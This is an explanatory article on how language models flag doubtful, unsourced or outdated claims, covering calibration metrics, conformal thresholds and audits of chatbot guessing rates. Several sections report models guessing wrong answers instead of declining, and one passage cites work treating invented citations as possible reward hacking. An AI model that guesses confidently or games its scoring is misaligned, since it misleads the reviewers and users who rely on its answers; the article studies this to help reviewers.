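# How language models flag their own uncertain, unsourced and out-of-date claims, and how far the flags can be trusted

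## Three ways a model can show a reviewer what to check

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. People use these models to draft reports, summaries and briefings. The drafts are fluent and mostly right, but they also contain false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. An invented date reads exactly like a real one, so a reviewer has to check the text before anyone uses it. A flag is any signal, from the model or a tool attached to it, that a claim needs checking. A claim is a single statement that the reviewer can check on its own and find true or false.

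Reviewers rarely have time to check everything. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) asked five models from 2024 and 2025 for biographies and for facts about subjects such as mountains and nerves. A typical answer held about 25 claims. Wikipedia supported 65 to 79% of them, depending on the model and the subject, which leaves five to nine unsupported claims in each answer. In *SeSE*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) found false claims at a similar rate in long answers from two newer models, 28% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 25% for Gemini-3-Flash. The models in both studies wrote from memory, so the rate for a briefing with documents attached may be quite different. Any rate above zero leaves the reviewer with the same difficulty, because the errors could be anywhere in the text.

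### One briefing, four versions

Suppose a council official asks a model for six sentences on the city's tram line and attaches the operator's annual report for 2024. (City, people and figures are fictional.) The model returns this:

> (1) Marrowby's tram line opened in 1998. (2) It runs 14 kilometres from the harbour to the university. (3) About 58 per cent of households in the city own a car. (4) At the opening, Mayor Ruth Aldane called the line "a promise kept to everyone who walks". (5) The city's transport commissioner is Tomas Verrin. (6) The line carries 31,000 passengers a day at a flat fare of 2 crowns, which brings in about 62,000 crowns a day.

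Two of these statements are false. Aldane never said those words, and Verrin left the post four months ago. The plain text gives a reviewer no reason to check either statement first.

The official could also ask for a check list, which is a list of the claims the model rates as most likely to be wrong, weakest first:

> 1. Aldane's words at the opening (sentence 4) are 40% likely to be right.
> 2. The share of households with a car (sentence 3) is 60% likely to be right.
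> 3. The length of the line (sentence 2) is 75% likely to be right. The report gives 14 kilometres in its text and 12.4 in a table.

An official with ten minutes looks up the quotation first and immediately finds an error. The claim about Verrin is also false, but it isn't on the list because the model rated it at 95%. It is an unflagged error, meaning a false claim without a flag, and a confident error, meaning a false claim to which the model gives high confidence.

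Inline markers are tags, colours or underlines in the text itself, at the claim they concern:

> (1) Marrowby's tram line opened in 1998 [no source]. (2) It runs for 14 kilometres [unsure], from the harbour to the university. (3) About 58 per cent of households in the city own a car [unsure, no source]. (4) At the opening, Mayor Ruth Aldane called the line "a promise kept to everyone who walks" [unsure, no source]. (5) The city's transport commissioner is Tomas Verrin [no source]. (6) The line carries 31,000 passengers a day at a flat fare of 2 crowns, which brings in about 62,000 crowns a day.

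Verrin now has a flag. But so do five of the six sentences, and the tags give no order in which to take them.

The last version leaves the text alone and adds a cutoff note:

> The training data end in January 2026, and the attached report covers 2024. Car ownership (3), the commissioner (5), and the passenger numbers and fare (6) may have changed since.

The first date in the note is the model's knowledge cutoff, the date on which, according to the developer, its training data end. The model's knowledge of a particular subject often stops earlier. The note flags Verrin because office-holders change, and it would do so even if the model were certain of the name.

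### Doubt, missing sources and old information

The flags in these versions mean three different things: "I doubt this", "I have no source for this" and "this may have changed". Any one of them can apply to a claim without the other two.

| Claim in the briefing | "I doubt this" | "I have no source" | "This may have changed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line is 14 kilometres long | yes | | |
| The line opened in 1998 | | yes | |
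| The fare is 2 crowns | | | yes |
| Aldane's words at the opening | yes | yes | |
| Verrin is the commissioner | | yes | yes |
| 58 per cent of households own a car | yes | yes | yes |

The length has a source, but that source gives conflicting figures for it. The model supplied the opening year from memory. The year is very probably right and will never change, but the reviewer has no document to check it against. The operator's report states the fare clearly, but the operator may have raised it since.

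Each meaning calls for different work. If the model doubts a claim, the reviewer has a reason to find out whether it is true. If a claim has no source, its provenance is missing, meaning the record of whether it came from a retrieved document, the user's material, a calculation or the model's memory. The reviewer then has to find a document that supports the claim, which is often already correct. If the information is old, the reviewer needs to check a current page, even if the claim was true when it was written. Ordinary language has different ways to express at least the first two. English "might" expresses how sure a speaker is, while some languages have a separate word ending that shows whether the speaker saw an event or only heard about it.

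A tool that prints one colour for all three meanings leaves the reviewer guessing which job to do.

### Splitting a text into claims

Sentence 6 of the briefing contains three claims: the number of passengers, the fare and the daily income. A single score of 70% for the whole sentence would not show which number is weak. Bouchard and colleagues graded their answers by sentence and by claim, and 35 to 58% of sentences passed, compared with 65 to 79% of claims. Their scoring methods were also worse at telling true from false for sentences than for claims.

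A language model usually does the splitting, and it need not be the one that wrote the text. It is told to rewrite the text as short statements that each contain one piece of information and make sense on their own. For example, "It runs for 14 kilometres" becomes "The Marrowby tram line is 14 kilometres long".

However, small claims lose context. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." One existing tool splits this into pieces, the first of which is "France has population of 64.5 million". This omits the year and the exclusion, so a checker who counts the overseas departments will mark it wrong. Another tool keeps the sentence whole, so one wrong detail, such as the year, makes the entire claim false. TriQua stores a core statement with its qualifiers attached (the year and the exclusion)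 and marks which part failed the check.

Splitting an answer into separate claims adds errors. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, compared 30 machine-split samples with their own manual splits and put the error rate at 6.4%, counting missing claims, claims split too finely and wrong judgments about whether a claim is true. The sample is small, but any claim lost in splitting will also be missing from the reviewer's list of claims to check.

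### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence for each claim is to ask the model, either with the original question or in a second message. Its stated confidence (papers call this verbalized confidence) is a probability or a phrase for how sure it is. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tried both ways of asking in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, using 100 trivia questions on DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Rewording the confidence question while keeping the answers fixed moved the scores by 4 to 8 percentage points on average and moved between 4 and 9% of answers across an 80% threshold.

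A second method uses the model's token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each. The usual score for an answer is the geometric mean of these probabilities, which keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. If "58 per cent" takes three tokens with probabilities 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8, their product is 0.216 and the cube root of that is 0.6. Only the first token gives the figure, so the predictable words "per cent" have doubled the score. A variant avoids this by showing the model its finished claim, asking "True or False?" and reading the probability of the token "True". Some tools also display token probabilities directly. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) describes a display that colours every word in one of five tiers, with dark green for 0.8 and above.

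Token scores depend heavily on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) scored the same answers from five open models in different contexts. The average score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, and the answers' ranking by score also changed. Many users can't see these probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations.

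The third method samples several answers to the same question and compares them, on the theory that claims a model makes up vary more between answers than facts it has learned. Zhang and colleagues drew 20 extra answers and had a language model judge, for each claim, how many of them supported it. The claim's confidence is the share of answers that support it, which depends on whether answers that never mention the claim are counted. If 6 answers support a claim, 2 contradict it and 12 don't mention it, the confidence is 6/20, or 0.3, with the silent answers included and 6/8, or 0.75, without them. Including them ranked claims better for all three of the small models they compared, on all three question sets, so an omission seems to carry information.

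Repeated sampling takes many times the computing of a single answer, and it fails when a model has learned something false. In the test by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash got nine trivia questions wrong, and it gave the same wrong answer to four of them in all three repeat runs.

All three methods produce only "I doubt this" flags. If Verrin held the post throughout the period the training data cover, the model will state high confidence in the name, give its tokens high probabilities and repeat it in 20 samples out of 20, even if someone else holds the post now. Meyer and colleagues exclude claims whose truth changes over time from their findings.

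### Calibration and discrimination

Once every claim has a confidence score, the scores can be judged on calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often its claims are true, so about 80% of the claims it scores at 80% should be true. If only five out of ten such claims are true, the model is overconfident by 30 points. Discrimination is how well the scores separate true claims from false ones, even if the scores are all too high or too low.

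Take ten claims, eight true and two false, and three models that rate them differently.

| Model | Rating of the eight true claims | Rating of the two false claims | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.5 |
| Ordered | 95% | 85% | 0.21 | 0.147 | 1 |
| Reversed | 85% | 95% | 0.31 | 0.199 | 0 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. It sorts claims into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of true claims in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

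ECE = Σ (claims in bin ÷ all claims) × |share true in bin − average confidence in bin|

The ordered model's eight claims at 95% are all true, a gap of 0.05, and its two claims at 85% are both false, a gap of 0.85. Weighting each gap by its share of the claims gives 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.21.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome. With pᵢ for the confidence in claim i, and yᵢ equal to 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

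Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better, and confident errors raise it the most. The score reflects both qualities because, as *EpiCaR* (2026) notes, it splits into calibration, resolution (how much the share of true claims varies between confidence levels) and the uncertainty of the task itself. In the example, calibration adds 0.147 to the ordered model's score and nothing to the flat model's, but resolution subtracts 0.160 from the ordered model's score, so the ordered model does slightly better.

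AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone:

AUROC = probability that a random true claim has higher confidence than a random false one, with ties counting half

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. Eight true and two false claims make 16 pairs. If a model rates every true claim above both false ones, the bet wins on all 16 pairs, an AUROC of 1. If the model instead rated one true claim at 80%, below both false ones, the bet would win on 14 of 16, an AUROC of 0.875. Subtracting 30 points from every rating would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the ratings.

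The flat model is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help with choosing what to check. A reviewer with time for two claims would have to pick at random and would find 0.4 errors on average. With the ordered model, two checks find both errors, even though its 85% rating for those claims looks safe. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that any constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated, and that good calibration across a whole collection can hide bad calibration in part of it. Suppose a model gives each of 100 claims 80% confidence, and 70 of 80 dates and 10 of 20 quotations are true. The 80% matches the overall accuracy but is much too high for the quotations, only half of which are true.

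Real models show the same split between calibration and ranking. When Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash in a second message how likely its answers were to be true, its average reply was 78%, while 91% of the answers were right. Its ECE was poor, at 0.13, but its AUROC was 0.92, though that figure is rough because the sample had only nine errors. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite pattern when a small open model, Qwen2-7B, rated its own long factual answers from 0 to 10. Those ratings had an ECE of 0.035 and an AUROC of 0.63, while agreement among samples had a worse ECE, 0.063, and a much better AUROC, 0.82. A reviewer who checks the lowest-scored claims first would do better with the sampled scores, but one who plans to skip every claim above 90% also needs good calibration, because that rule relies on the scores matching how often the claims are right.

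## Theory: what flags can and cannot do for a reviewer

### What a ranking is worth

Suppose a briefing contains 40 claims, 6 of them false, and the reviewer has time to check 8. Before any checking, its accuracy is 34/40, or 85%. If the reviewer picks 8 claims at random, the reviewer will find 8 × 6/40 = 1.2 errors on average. Correcting those leaves 4.8 errors and raises accuracy to 88%. Now suppose the model supplies a check list of 8 claims that includes 4 of the 6 false ones. Checking those 8 instead and correcting the errors leaves 2 errors and raises accuracy to 95%.

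dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, use a general formula for this in a study of tweets about disasters. For n claims, of which the reviewer checks c:

accuracy after review = (n − c)/n × accuracy of the unchecked claims + c/n × accuracy of the checked claims

In the example, this gives 0.8 × 93.75% + 0.2 × 100% = 95%. The first percentage must be the accuracy of the unchecked claims alone. Using the whole text's accuracy of 85% instead gives 88%, which is the result of checking claims at random and leaves out the benefit of the ranking.

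The 100% in the second term is an assumption that dela Cruz and colleagues make: the reviewer corrects every error on the list and spoils nothing. Real reviewers miss errors, and they sometimes "correct" a claim that was right. Let E be the number of false claims in the text and k the number of those on the list. Let d be the chance that the reviewer corrects a false claim and f the chance that the reviewer spoils a true one. Then:

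accuracy after review = 1 − (E − d·k + f·(c − k)) / n

The table compares a perfect reviewer with one who corrects 75% of the false claims on the list and introduces errors into 5% of the true ones.

| How the 8 claims are chosen | Errors among the 8 | Accuracy, perfect reviewer | Accuracy, fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.2 on average | 88% | 86.4% |
| Check list from the example | 4 | 95% | 92% |
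| Best possible list | 6 | 100% | 96% |
| List that misses every error | 0 | 85% | 84% |

With the check list, the fallible reviewer gains 5.6 points over a random check instead of 7. The last row is worse than no review, because the reviewer has nothing to correct and can only introduce errors. Checking helps when d·k is larger than f·(c − k), which at these rates means the list must contain more than 0.5 errors on average.

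### How long the list should be

A reviewer who asks for the five weakest claims gets five claims, however many errors the text contains. If it has none, all five are true and the checking was unnecessary. If it has twenty, all five may be false, and another fifteen remain. The reviewer can't tell from the list which case applies, because a ranking gives only the order of the claims.

Adding a probability to each claim solves this if the probabilities are calibrated. A claim with confidence p adds 1 − p to the expected number of errors, so 32 unlisted claims with an average confidence of 94% should contain about 32 × 0.06 = 1.9 errors. Probabilities also give the reviewer a stopping rule. If a check takes three minutes and a missed error takes an hour to repair, a claim is worth checking if its chance of being wrong is above 3/60, or 5%. The list then contains every claim below 95%, however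 many there are. The reviewer stops too early if the model is overconfident.

A reviewer who doesn't trust the probabilities can check a random sample of the claims left off the list, but a small sample proves little. Suppose the reviewer checks 10 of the 32 unlisted claims and all are true. The other 22 could still contain 7 errors, since if 7 of the 32 claims were false, a random sample of 10 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

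### Errors the model is sure of

Two errors in the 40-claim example were not on the list. Suppose the model rated both at 97% and rated 30 of the true claims lower. A reviewer who started with the lowest-rated claim would have to check 34 claims, the 4 errors with lower ratings and the 30 true claims, before reaching either one. A list based on a model's confidence can only put an error near the top if the model gave it a low rating.

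Better calibration doesn't remove this limit. If a perfectly calibrated model rates 1,000 claims at 95%, 50 of them are false, and they have the same score as the other 950. If the model is overconfident, more than 50 are false. *CalibraRL* (2026) reports a test in which accuracy tended to rise with confidence, but the expected calibration error was 0.318 and many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8.

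Repeated sampling can still catch a confident error if the model's answer changes from one sample to the next, but not errors the model learned as facts, such as the name of Tomas Verrin, the former commissioner in the Marrowby briefing. To catch those, the reviewer needs outside evidence, or a flag for a missing source or old information.

### Why models guess

A model may also have doubts and leave them out of its text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way developers test models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so guessing always gives a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore one with the same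 knowledge that signals its uncertainty correctly and never invents anything. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so they keep selecting for guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one, WildBench, gave partial credit.

Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. For a confidence target t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" still scores 0. A model with probability p of being right then expects

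p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive only if p is above t. A target of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% a penalty of 3, and 90% a penalty of 9.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how much the scoring can matter. They gave two OpenAI models the SimpleQA benchmark's 4,326 short factual questions without mentioning a scoring rule.

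| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made more than three times as many errors. With a penalty of 1 point per error, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56 for the same answers. Under instructions that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of the questions unanswered, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

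They also tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy (from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro). With a stated penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, it raised every model's score (from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro). The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better to answer nothing.

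*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the whole explanation. It argues that a model never chooses between answering and abstaining, since it only computes the next token, and that incentives can therefore change the style of its output but not its tendency to make things up. Models do work this way, but "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and training or instructions can make it more or less probable. The drop in the share of questions GPT-5-mini left unanswered, from 63.2% to 1.5%, is hard to describe as a change of style.

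*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that a model may invent an answer because it can't retrieve the fact or because its training rewarded it for answering instead of abstaining, and that the 2025 analysis names both causes but doesn't separate them by experiment. It is also unclear how easily models learn to follow a stated confidence target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier attempt to train this behaviour did not make models respond differently to different targets.

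The scoring argument gives a reviewer reason not to read much into a lack of flags, since the model may have guessed. It gives less reason to doubt check lists, because a model that guessed in its text may still be able to rank its guesses when someone asks.

### False facts that come from pretraining

In pretraining, the first stage of a language model's development, the model learns to predict the text of a very large collection. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a model that does this well must produce some false facts, even if every document in the collection is true.

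The proof covers arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 reports of lunches, and 500 of them describe a lunch that appears nowhere else. The Good-Turing estimate takes the share of items seen exactly once as the chance that the next item will be new, so about half of future reports will describe lunches that aren't in the data. A model that imitates the reports well has to produce new lunches about half the time too. The data don't show which of these took place, and there are far more imaginable lunches than real ones, so nearly all the new lunches the model produces will be false.

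With probability of at least 99%, for n training documents:

rate of false facts ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible false ones) − 7/√n

The rate is at least 16% if 20% of the facts appear once, miscalibration is 3 points, there are a million documents, and each truth has a million possible falsehoods.

In this theorem, "calibrated" means that a model generates pieces of information about as often as such information occurs in real text, not that the confidence it states is accurate. A model could be calibrated in this sense, make false claims about lunches half the time and still put an accurate probability beside every claim, so the theorem sets no limit on how accurate flags can be.

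The theorem also assumes that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, and that each contains at most one such fact and no errors. False statements must vastly outnumber true ones, no unseen fact can be much more likely than the rest, and the model must write without a prompt. For birthdays, the bound at 99% confidence is uninformative because each person has only 364 possible wrong dates, so the third term alone subtracts 300/364, or 0.82. Kalai and colleagues later proved a version that allows for prompts and "I don't know" answers, in which the corresponding term is only 2/364. If 20% of birthdays appear once in the data, they expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

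The bound doesn't apply to arithmetic and other facts that follow rules. It also doesn't predict errors about facts that appear many times in the training data, such as capital cities. Books and articles usually appear many times too, yet models have often invented references to them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible reason. They also see no clear statistical reason why a model should contradict a document it has been given, since a tool can compare the text with the document and filter out the mistakes.

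Miao and Kearns's *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship in a controlled setting, and Kalai and colleagues say the results largely support it. *Innovation* (2026) separates the question of whether a calibrated model must produce any false facts from the question of how often, which the theorem answers together. It notes that one version of the bound no longer guarantees any false facts once the training collection is large enough, which might suggest that more data would solve the problem. It then strengthens the result on whether false facts must occur and derives new lower bounds on their rate.

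Kalai and Vempala note that their theorem does not make false statements inevitable in a finished product, and that later training can reduce false facts but makes the model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never invents a fact, but it predicts ordinary text poorly. The theorem gives a reviewer a hint about where to look, since minor dates and names that few documents mention are riskier than facts that appear everywhere.

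Kalai and colleagues derive their results from a more general link between writing and judging. They use a model's own probabilities to sort statements into valid and invalid, and prove that, apart from small correction terms, the model's error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in this test. A model that writes 10% false statements would therefore misjudge at most about 5% of the test items. Half of those items are valid statements and the other half are errors picked at random, but a check list has to find the model's own errors, which are falsehoods it assigned enough probability to write. The theorem does not limit how often the model would misjudge those errors.

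### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a known error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto applied it to the claims in a text in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) sets out the recipe, which works like this for a council with 99 old briefings:

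1. Split each briefing into claims, give every claim a confidence score, and have people label it true or false.
2. For each briefing, write down the score of its highest-scoring false claim. If the false claims score 0.40 and 0.72, write down 0.72, because removing everything up to that score leaves only true claims. If there are no false claims, write down 0.
3. Choose the share of failures to tolerate, α, for example 10%. Sort the n = 99 numbers from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which here is position 90. Suppose this number is 0.83.
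4. In each new briefing, remove every claim that scores 0.83 or less.

After step 4, a new briefing that resembles the old ones has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims. Nobody knows the score of its highest-scoring false claim yet, but when ranked with the old briefings' scores, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. In at least 90 of those places, the score is no higher than 0.83, so step 4 removes every false claim.

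A reviewer can check the low-scoring claims instead of deleting them. The threshold sets the point where the reviewer can stop, which a ranking alone does not. Once the reviewer has correctly dealt with every claim scoring up to 0.83, at least 90% of briefings will be free of errors.

The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but poor scores make the list longer. If more than 10% of the old briefings contain a false claim scored at 0.97, the threshold rises to at least 0.97, and most of the true claims may fall below it. Confident errors therefore leave the reviewer with more true claims to check or delete. Better rankings reduce that number. In 2024, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues built a network that links claims to the sampled answers supporting them, and scored each claim by its position in the network (*Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*). When they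 set thresholds so that 95% of the remaining claims were true, their system produced 70% more true claims than earlier methods.

Deleting claims can also damage an argument. If a filter removes the tram fare but keeps the daily income, the reader can't see where the income figure comes from. *Coherent Factuality* therefore requires the remaining claims to make sense together. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) steers the model towards high-confidence text as it writes, instead of cutting claims afterwards, and reports more useful answers, especially where claims depend on each other.

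The 90% is an average, so like good overall calibration it can hide poor results in one group. If 96% of 80 routine briefings are clean but only 66% of 20 historical ones are, the average is still 90%. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) cites a proof that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee an exact rate for every kind of case.

### When new cases differ from the labelled ones

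The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new briefing could just as well have been one of the labelled ones. Suppose the council switches to a model that gives its false claims higher scores, and 30% of new briefings contain a false claim above 0.83. The threshold stays at 0.83, so only 70% of briefings have no false claim above it, and nothing in the output shows the change.

Small changes can break the assumption. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) lists differently worded questions, a new model for writing the text or splitting it into claims, and deliberate manipulation. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) adds changes to the settings a model runs with, even if the task stays the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* describes an attack that uses social pressure to change the model's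 behaviour. A standard repair gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new questions, but it can't help against this attack because the questions stay the same.

Another defence is to set aside unusual cases before applying the threshold. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) does this for a tool that translates written instructions into formal logic. Its filter lets through inputs that resemble the labelled examples and defers the rest. The paper also notes that no procedure with a finite sample can detect every shifted input. A council that changes its model, settings or subject matter therefore needs freshly labelled briefings before it can rely on the 90% again. Labels can also go out of date even if the council changes nothing. If they date from when Verrin was commissioner, they count his name as correct, and the threshold does not account for his departure.

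### Making a claim vaguer until it is safe

A tool can make a doubtful claim less precise instead of deleting or flagging it. "The line is about 12 to 14 kilometres long" is more likely to be true than "14 kilometres", and the reader still learns something. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, by Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, uses a conformal method to choose how vague to make a claim.

Their method samples 100 answers to a question and groups those that mean the same. Asked for the largest city in the United States, which is New York by population, a model might answer Los Angeles most often, and New York or Chicago at other times. The method starts with the most common answer and adds similar ones to form increasingly large sets. A language model then writes a claim that fits all the answers in a set and excludes the others. For the set with Los Angeles and New York, it writes that the largest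 city is "a coastal city", which is vaguer than the original answer but true.

The method uses labelled questions to choose a threshold for how many of the 100 samples a set must cover. A larger set doesn't always produce a more accurate sentence, so the method tests each candidate threshold separately and keeps those with strong evidence from the labelled data that the error rate is below the limit. In one example, the model was asked where Pepi Litman was born and first answered Kyiv, which is wrong. "A major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" was also wrong, but the claim became true once the method dropped "central or eastern".

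Jiang and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA and on questions that people had typed into Google. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, supplied the answers, and GPT-4o rewrote them. Accuracy stayed close to the guaranteed minimum on both sets. On SimpleQA the method did much better than withholding the least certain answers, and when its answers were very vague, the small model was more accurate than GPT-4o answering precisely. But the answers became steadily less informative. The rewriting is also imperfect. In a check of 53 examples, 81% of the answers that a person judged to fit a vague claim were in the intended set, and the claims covered 91% of the answers they should have.

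Vague claims also make the reviewer's job harder. "A major cultural center of Ukraine" gives the reviewer less to look up than "Kyiv", and without a marker nobody can tell that the model started from a more precise answer. The method also works only if the samples disagree. If all 100 name Verrin as commissioner, the first set already covers every answer, and the false claim stays as precise as it was.

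## Audits of deployed chatbots: how often they signal doubt unasked

Most chatbot users don't ask for check lists or conformal thresholds, so they see only the flags the model adds unasked, such as "I don't know" or "this figure may be out of date". Several organisations have counted how often models add such flags.

### Guessing instead of declining

The most current figures come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks language models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's test, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has one short, exact answer that only an expert is likely to know. The models must answer from memory, without documents or a search tool.

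Another model grades the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. "25" counts as partly right, "28.0" as wrong, and "I'm not certain of the exact value" as declining to answer. The firm then computes what it calls the hallucination rate, which is really a rate of guessing:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

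The guessing rate leaves out right answers and divides the number of wrong answers by the number of wrong answers plus declined questions. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its guessing rate is 20/40, or 50%.

| Model | Guessing rate, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
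| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The two OpenAI figures are from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the other three are from the firm's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. These five figures can't be compared with rates from 2025, because Artificial Analysis has since cut the test to 3,000 questions, removing many that had become too easy.

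These models were instructed to be clear if they didn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. They were also instructed to give only the answer, which leaves little room for a hedge such as "probably 24.8". An ordinary user gives neither instruction, so the same models may guess more or less often in normal use.

Differences in ability don't explain the spread. On the firm's overall index of ability, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59 at their top settings, yet Opus guessed more than four times as often. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models knew more but did not consistently guess less. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built on a database of linked facts, two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave answers that matched the facts on 38.8% of questions. Llama invented an answer to 30% and declined 31%, while Gemma invented an answer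 to 59% and declined fewer than 3%.

The most likely explanation is that developers train their models to behave differently when they lack an answer, though outside tests can't confirm this. Most benchmarks reward guessing, but the Artificial Analysis (2026) index does not. It gives accuracy a weight of 10% and not guessing a weight of 5%. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 answers and would guess a quarter of the others correctly. It earns 11 of the 15 available points if it declines to answer the 40 it doesn't know, and 7 if it guesses at all 40.

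On KGHaluBench, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions, which the paper considers too many to be useful. It recommends that models that decline also tell the user where to find the answer. For a reviewer, "I don't know who the commissioner is, but the council's website lists its officers" is a better flag than a bare refusal.

### What a guessing rate means for the answers a reviewer sees

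A reviewer reads the answers a model gave, and needs to know how many of those are wrong. The guessing rate doesn't say. With a for the share of all questions answered correctly and g for the guessing rate, and leaving partly right answers aside:

share of answers that are wrong = g(1 − a) / (a + g(1 − a))

The first three rows below use the rates that Jackson and colleagues reported in November 2025. The last row uses figures that Artificial Analysis listed in September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1, which answered 67% of questions correctly and scored 43. The score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it answered about 24% incorrectly.

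| Model | Questions answered correctly | Guessing rate | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 67% | about 73% | about 26% |

Haiku guessed far less often than GPT-5, but its answers were slightly more likely to be wrong because it could answer so few of the questions correctly. Fable 5.1 guessed at most of the questions it couldn't answer, yet about three quarters of its answers were right. The questions are deliberately hard, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary briefings. Still, a reviewer shouldn't choose a model by its guessing rate alone. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%.

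Suppose two models each answer half the questions correctly, but one has a guessing rate of 4% and the other 59%. For every 50 right answers, the first gives 2 wrong ones and the second about 30. The reviewer can trust a plain answer from the first model much more, because that model usually declines when it doesn't know.

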